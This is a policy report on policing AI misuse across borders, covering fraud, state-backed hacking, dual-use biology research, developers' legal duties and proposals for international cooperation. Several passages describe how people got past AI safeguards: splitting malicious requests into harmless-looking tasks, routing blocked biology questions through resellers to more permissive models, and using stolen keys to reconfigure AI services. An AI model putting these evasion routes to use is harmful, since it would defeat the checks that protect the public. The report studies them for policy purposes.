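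Police can sometimes undo the harm of fraud, which is almost never possible once abuse images are circulating. INTERPOL's I-GRIP system lets countries quickly block each other's suspicious transfers. When criminals impersonating a supplier targeted a trading firm in Singapore, authorities there and in Oman used it to block a $6.6 million payment. Police intercepted $293 million across the operation that included this case. That is probably a small share of what such gangs handle, since the digital wallet of one 20-year-old suspect in Thailand processed $122.5 million in ten months.

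China's Ministry of Public Security paid for the operation. It also funds the First Light series and hosted the closing meeting of the 2024 operation in Tianjin, according to INTERPOL's *USD 257 million seized in global police crackdown against online scams*. The countries taking part in 2026 included the United States, Russia and Myanmar, which cooperate on little else. China has a direct interest because scam gangs in South-East Asia also defraud people in China.

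INTERPOL doesn't mention AI in its account, so the operation is evidence about policing fraud rather than AI-assisted fraud. The difference hardly matters in law, because a prosecutor can prove fraud without showing how the offender wrote his messages. But AI could make the gangs harder to find. Police in Eswatini arrested 82 people and seized 240 devices from a network that made video calls to its victims from a replica Brazilian police station, with fake uniforms. A gang that generated the officers and the room with AI would need fewer people and no uniforms.

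It is also hard to tell from the totals what happened to the suspects. Palau deported 22 people who had worked in two scam centres in hotels, and they may have started again elsewhere. Police "solved" 23,715 of the 152,808 cases they analysed, or about 16%, but INTERPOL doesn't explain what counts as solved.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against resellers

The provider of a hosted model can also go to court itself. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group whose members collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online. They used the credentials to get into AI services, changed what the services would do, and sold access. The buyers made sexual images, including images of celebrities who had not consented.

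In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. After the court papers became public in January, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' personal details. By late February Microsoft had learned enough to name four people in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*. They were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also found two people in Illinois and Florida but did not name them, in case police wanted to investigate.

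The lawsuit avoided several obstacles in a cross-border criminal case. Microsoft did not need Iran or Vietnam to recognise an offence, because it was suing under American law. It already held records of the group's activity on its systems, and it could sue before it knew the defendants' names. But a court in Virginia can't arrest anyone in Iran. Microsoft reported no arrests and was still preparing to refer the suspects to police in the United States and abroad.

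Microsoft says the seizure had a powerful deterrent effect. Its evidence is that the members quarrelled, which doesn't show that any of them stopped. Police seizures of booter sites, which sell denial-of-service attacks, also alarmed the operators, but attacks returned to their previous level within about six weeks.

Stolen credentials create the same difficulty as stolen bank cards did in Operation Ore. The provider's records point first to the customer who lost them, so police could raid a victim of the theft. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes hackers who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic suspects that the hackers belong to ShinyHunters, an extortion group.

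### Hackers whose own government protects them

The same report describes a group of suspected Russian government hackers who used Claude at every stage of their work. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its own findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. They stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Their AI agents checked whether security software recognised the group's malware and, if it did, rewrote the malware. The hackers themselves mainly chose targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

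Hacking is a crime in both Ukraine and Russia. Anthropic detected the activity, had records of it, knew that one operator called himself "JackPoterz", and disrupted the group's use of Claude. But if the attribution is right, Ukraine would have to ask Russia to arrest people who were working for Russia. In any case, the Russian constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. INTERPOL probably couldn't help either, because its constitution bars it from political and military matters.

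Misuse of AI by state-linked groups is now a common problem. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, according to Fortune (2025). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers have since used AI to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters.

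A victim's government can still attack the hackers' equipment. In June 2026 American authorities seized 13 web domains belonging to fake consulting firms, which they said China had used to recruit people with access to secrets. An FBI official said that Chinese intelligence was trying to use AI-generated content in this recruitment, according to The Washington Times (2026).

A larger seizure in August illustrates the difficulty better, although it concerned conventional hacking tools. The Justice Department said a group called QTFY, employed by a private company in Nanjing, had sold hacking services. Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure* reports that the group's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army. The FBI could disrupt two of the group's systems because they relied on fixed web addresses,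 which a court let it seize. Uren (2026) supports such action in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* but expects the groups to rebuild. After the United States disrupted another Chinese network in late 2023, a sister network more than doubled in size.

China's foreign ministry said the accusation against QTFY lacked evidence (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). The Justice Department also corrected its own announcement within days. It had first said that the hackers claimed victims across the US Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA, but the revised version called these bodies targets and said the hackers had breached only some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). Defence lawyers in the Playpen cases could challenge the FBI's evidence in court, but nobody is likely to stand trial over QTFY, so the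 public has to choose between two governments' accounts.

Hackers without government backing are much easier to arrest. Uren mentions two suspected members of a hacking group, accused of attacks on widely used software, whom Australian police arrested in Western Australia around the same time. He also mentions two Nigerians who had just been extradited to the United States, about three years after their arrest, over sextortion that led to teenagers' deaths.

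Undetected AI-assisted hacking is hard to measure. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks, lists 289 between January 2023 and 17 November 2026, 177 of them in 2026. It can't include attacks that nobody noticed. For 170 of the 289, the published accounts don't name the AI model, so an outside investigator would not know which provider might have records. Automation could make some attacks easier to notice. Google's researchers found that Russian-speaking hackers had run a fully automated attack with tools that sacrificed stealth for speed and left many traces, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

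Hacking tools that people can copy are as hard to recall as open-weight models. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the developer of ARTEX withdrew it on 8 October 2026, but the FBI found people still using copies and a paid edition. Police can at least try to trace payments for the paid edition.

### Biological research that may be lawful

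Almost every state has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has also required all states to outlaw such weapons for terrorists and other non-state groups. States therefore broadly agree on the offence, but it is much harder to recognise than an abuse image, because the same experiment can contribute to a vaccine or to a weapon.

Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. It doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. In May 2026 its software blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators then found a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not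 offer its models. They banned the accounts and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The reseller regained access within days, and later redirected sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

Another researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used weaker ones, which mostly provided clerical help. In a third case, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The software allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

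These scientists had broken Anthropic's rules about where people may use its models, but police could not have arrested them for that. A request for mutual legal assistance (MLA) has to state the suspect's alleged crime, and the scientists may not have committed one. Anthropic withheld their names because publishing them could expose the scientists to harm. By contrast, a company that finds a known abuse image has to report the customer to the CyberTipline.

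Hacking can be just as ambiguous. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who find flaws in their systems, and one of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he was extorting. He could have used the same AI-generated analysis of a company's software both to claim a bounty lawfully and to extort the company.

### A developer that neglects its duties

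Suppose a law requires developers to test each new model for its ability to help with weapons, and a foreign company releases one without testing it. The regulator knows who is responsible but may not learn that the test was skipped until somebody misuses the model. The company holds the records, and the regulator can't get them through mutual legal assistance (MLA) unless the breach is a crime.

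If the law required "reasonable" safeguards instead of a specific test, the regulator would also have to decide how often a safeguard may fail. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but was less consistent when he split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. A regulator could reasonably consider that record either good or inadequate. Anthropic published these failures voluntarily, and a company that expected a fine for each one might publish much less.

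Enforcement is easier when the breach is public and the company wants to keep its customers, as X's rapid changes to Grok suggest. A small developer that gives its model away and has no business in the regulator's country has much less reason to comply.

### The five steps compared

The ratings below are judgements drawn from these cases and from the record on child exploitation.

| Step | Fraud | Hacking | Biological or chemical weapons | Developer's breach of duty |
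|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared offence | Strong: a crime nearly everywhere, with or without AI | Strong on paper, but states don't prosecute their own spies | Strong for weapons, weak for research that could lead to them | Weak: duties differ, and a breach is seldom a crime |
| Detection | Good: victims lose money and many complain | Mixed: automated attacks can be noisy, but spies try to stay hidden | Poor: dangerous requests resemble ordinary science | Poor: outsiders can't see that a company skipped a test |
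| Identification | Mixed: payments leave a trail, but gangs use other people's accounts | Mixed: investigators often find a group or an alias rather than a person | Mixed: resellers conceal the real user | Easy: the developer is usually known |
| Usable evidence | Good: bank records and seized devices | Mixed: logs exist, but intelligence agencies may refuse to reveal theirs | Poor: prosecutors must prove what the work was for | Mixed: the company holds it, and MLA is for criminal cases |
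| Action | Good where the local police cooperate, and banks can stop payments | Poor if the hacker works for his own government | Has to come before anyone uses the weapon | Good against a company with local business, poor otherwise |

Fraud is the most similar to child exploitation, and it is easier to police in one respect because victims often report it. The other three each have at least one step where more police cooperation would achieve little.

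### Harm that has to be prevented

Police have never come close to catching everyone who views abuse images, but each arrest can still protect children. Partial enforcement also helps against fraud. If scams are equally large and police stop 30% of them, losses fall by about 30%.

Policing weapons that could kill thousands of people is different, because a single failure may outweigh many successes. Suppose ten groups are each capable of building such a weapon, and police have a 90% chance of stopping each group, which is a far higher success rate than any police force achieves against child exploitation. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one group is not stopped.

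Police can arrest people for planning an attack only if they know about the plan, and an AI provider may see it before they do. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. No foreign police force could easily have arrested these people, but Anthropic could close their accounts. Doing so did not stop the programme entirely, because the cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

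### States that profit from some offenders

A government's willingness to help depends more on the offence than on its general relations with the country asking. China pays for an international operation against scammers, while the United States says China's security ministry buys services from hackers, and both policies serve China's interests. Governments rarely gain anything from people who trade abuse images, which is one reason the FBI found even normally reluctant countries helpful in the Playpen case.

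Sometimes the state is the customer for the AI work itself. A consultant, probably in Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The system let the service compile a file on any phone number without first showing that it had legal authority. Anthropic banned the account, but the system kept working because it runs on local AI models. Mali is unlikely to help another country prosecute the consultant for building something its own intelligence service wanted.

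### A rapid-response network of safety institutes

After the Grok affair, Just Security proposed a standing network of government AI safety institutes from the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, with China included. Members would have to share data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crossed a border. Separate agreements would require at least a minimal response from each country. Governments could set these up within months, whereas a treaty could take a decade.

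The network would probably be more useful in a case like the biology reseller's, which only a few companies and governments knew about, than in a public scandal like the one over Grok. If every large provider had received the reseller's account and payment details within 48 hours, the reseller would have had fewer providers to turn to.

The main objection is that most of these institutes test models and advise governments but cannot search a server or arrest anyone. They would have to pass the information on to police or regulators, who might have no power to act on it either. The institutes also depend on companies to tell them about misuse, so the network would need a duty on companies to report it. Members would also have to agree on what data they were willing to send to China.

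### Exchange between the United States and China

*AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Kyle Chan proposes that the American and Chinese governments agree on safety guidelines for AI models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and open a crisis hotline. The hotline would help if, for example, a terrorist group attacked an American power company and made the attack appear to come from China.

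Chan points out that American and Chinese companies make the vast majority of the best models, so if only one country restricted help with biological weapons, a terrorist could use a model from the other. Both countries would also be potential targets. Operation First Light partly supports his case, since it shows that China will cooperate, and even pay, when offenders threaten its own people.

The plan depends on separating non-state offenders from states, which can be difficult, as the case of QTFY shows. If the American account is right, a warning to Beijing about the company would go to a government that was buying its services. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, acknowledges that private companies and developers often operate between the two categories. Another danger is that governments may define offences politically. Anthropic found that a Chinese state security office had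 used Claude to write reports on dissidents abroad, and the reports treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. Exchanging names could help China find such people.

This objection applies much more strongly to sharing names than to common guidelines, which don't require information about anyone. Qi suggests starting with measures that countries could adopt in parallel, such as restrictions on what models will say about chemical and biological weapons. That seems the most practical part of the plan, although checking compliance would be hard. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, points out that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which depend on large, distinctive sites.

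Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese contributor, doubts that two countries are enough, because offenders could turn to the least regulated system anywhere. Zheng wants the two governments to agree on red lines for AI and then promote them in regional and global forums. Zheng cites as a precedent their 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but admits it was largely symbolic. Progress has been slow. The two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive results, and their presidents called for more cooperation on AI when they met in South Korea in 2025.

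### Duties on developers instead of pursuit of users

The third approach is to spend less effort finding users and require developers to make their models harder to misuse. It suits the most dangerous kinds of misuse because safeguards work before the harm occurs and don't depend on the user's government. The bird-flu researcher was in a country where Anthropic offers no service, and nobody arrested or publicly named the researcher. The safeguards still prevented the researcher from using the stronger models for that work. Since a few companies make most of the best models, a few governments could regulate most of them.

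But a duty on one developer does little if users can switch to another, as the biology reseller's customers could. It also doesn't affect copies of a model that people already run themselves, and it leaves the offender free to try again. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) argue that AI governance already concentrates on developers and neglects users. They point out that companies' investigations have shown it is possible to track people who misuse AI, and they want responsibility divided between developers and users.

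They also favour mandatory reporting, which would combine the approaches by making developers give the authorities leads about users. Police could act on many of those leads in fraud cases, but in biology, reporting every scientist who seemed suspicious would give them the names of people who may have committed no crime. A duty to warn other providers about a reseller that had evaded a ban would probably be more useful, because those providers could close the reseller's accounts without proving what its customers intended.
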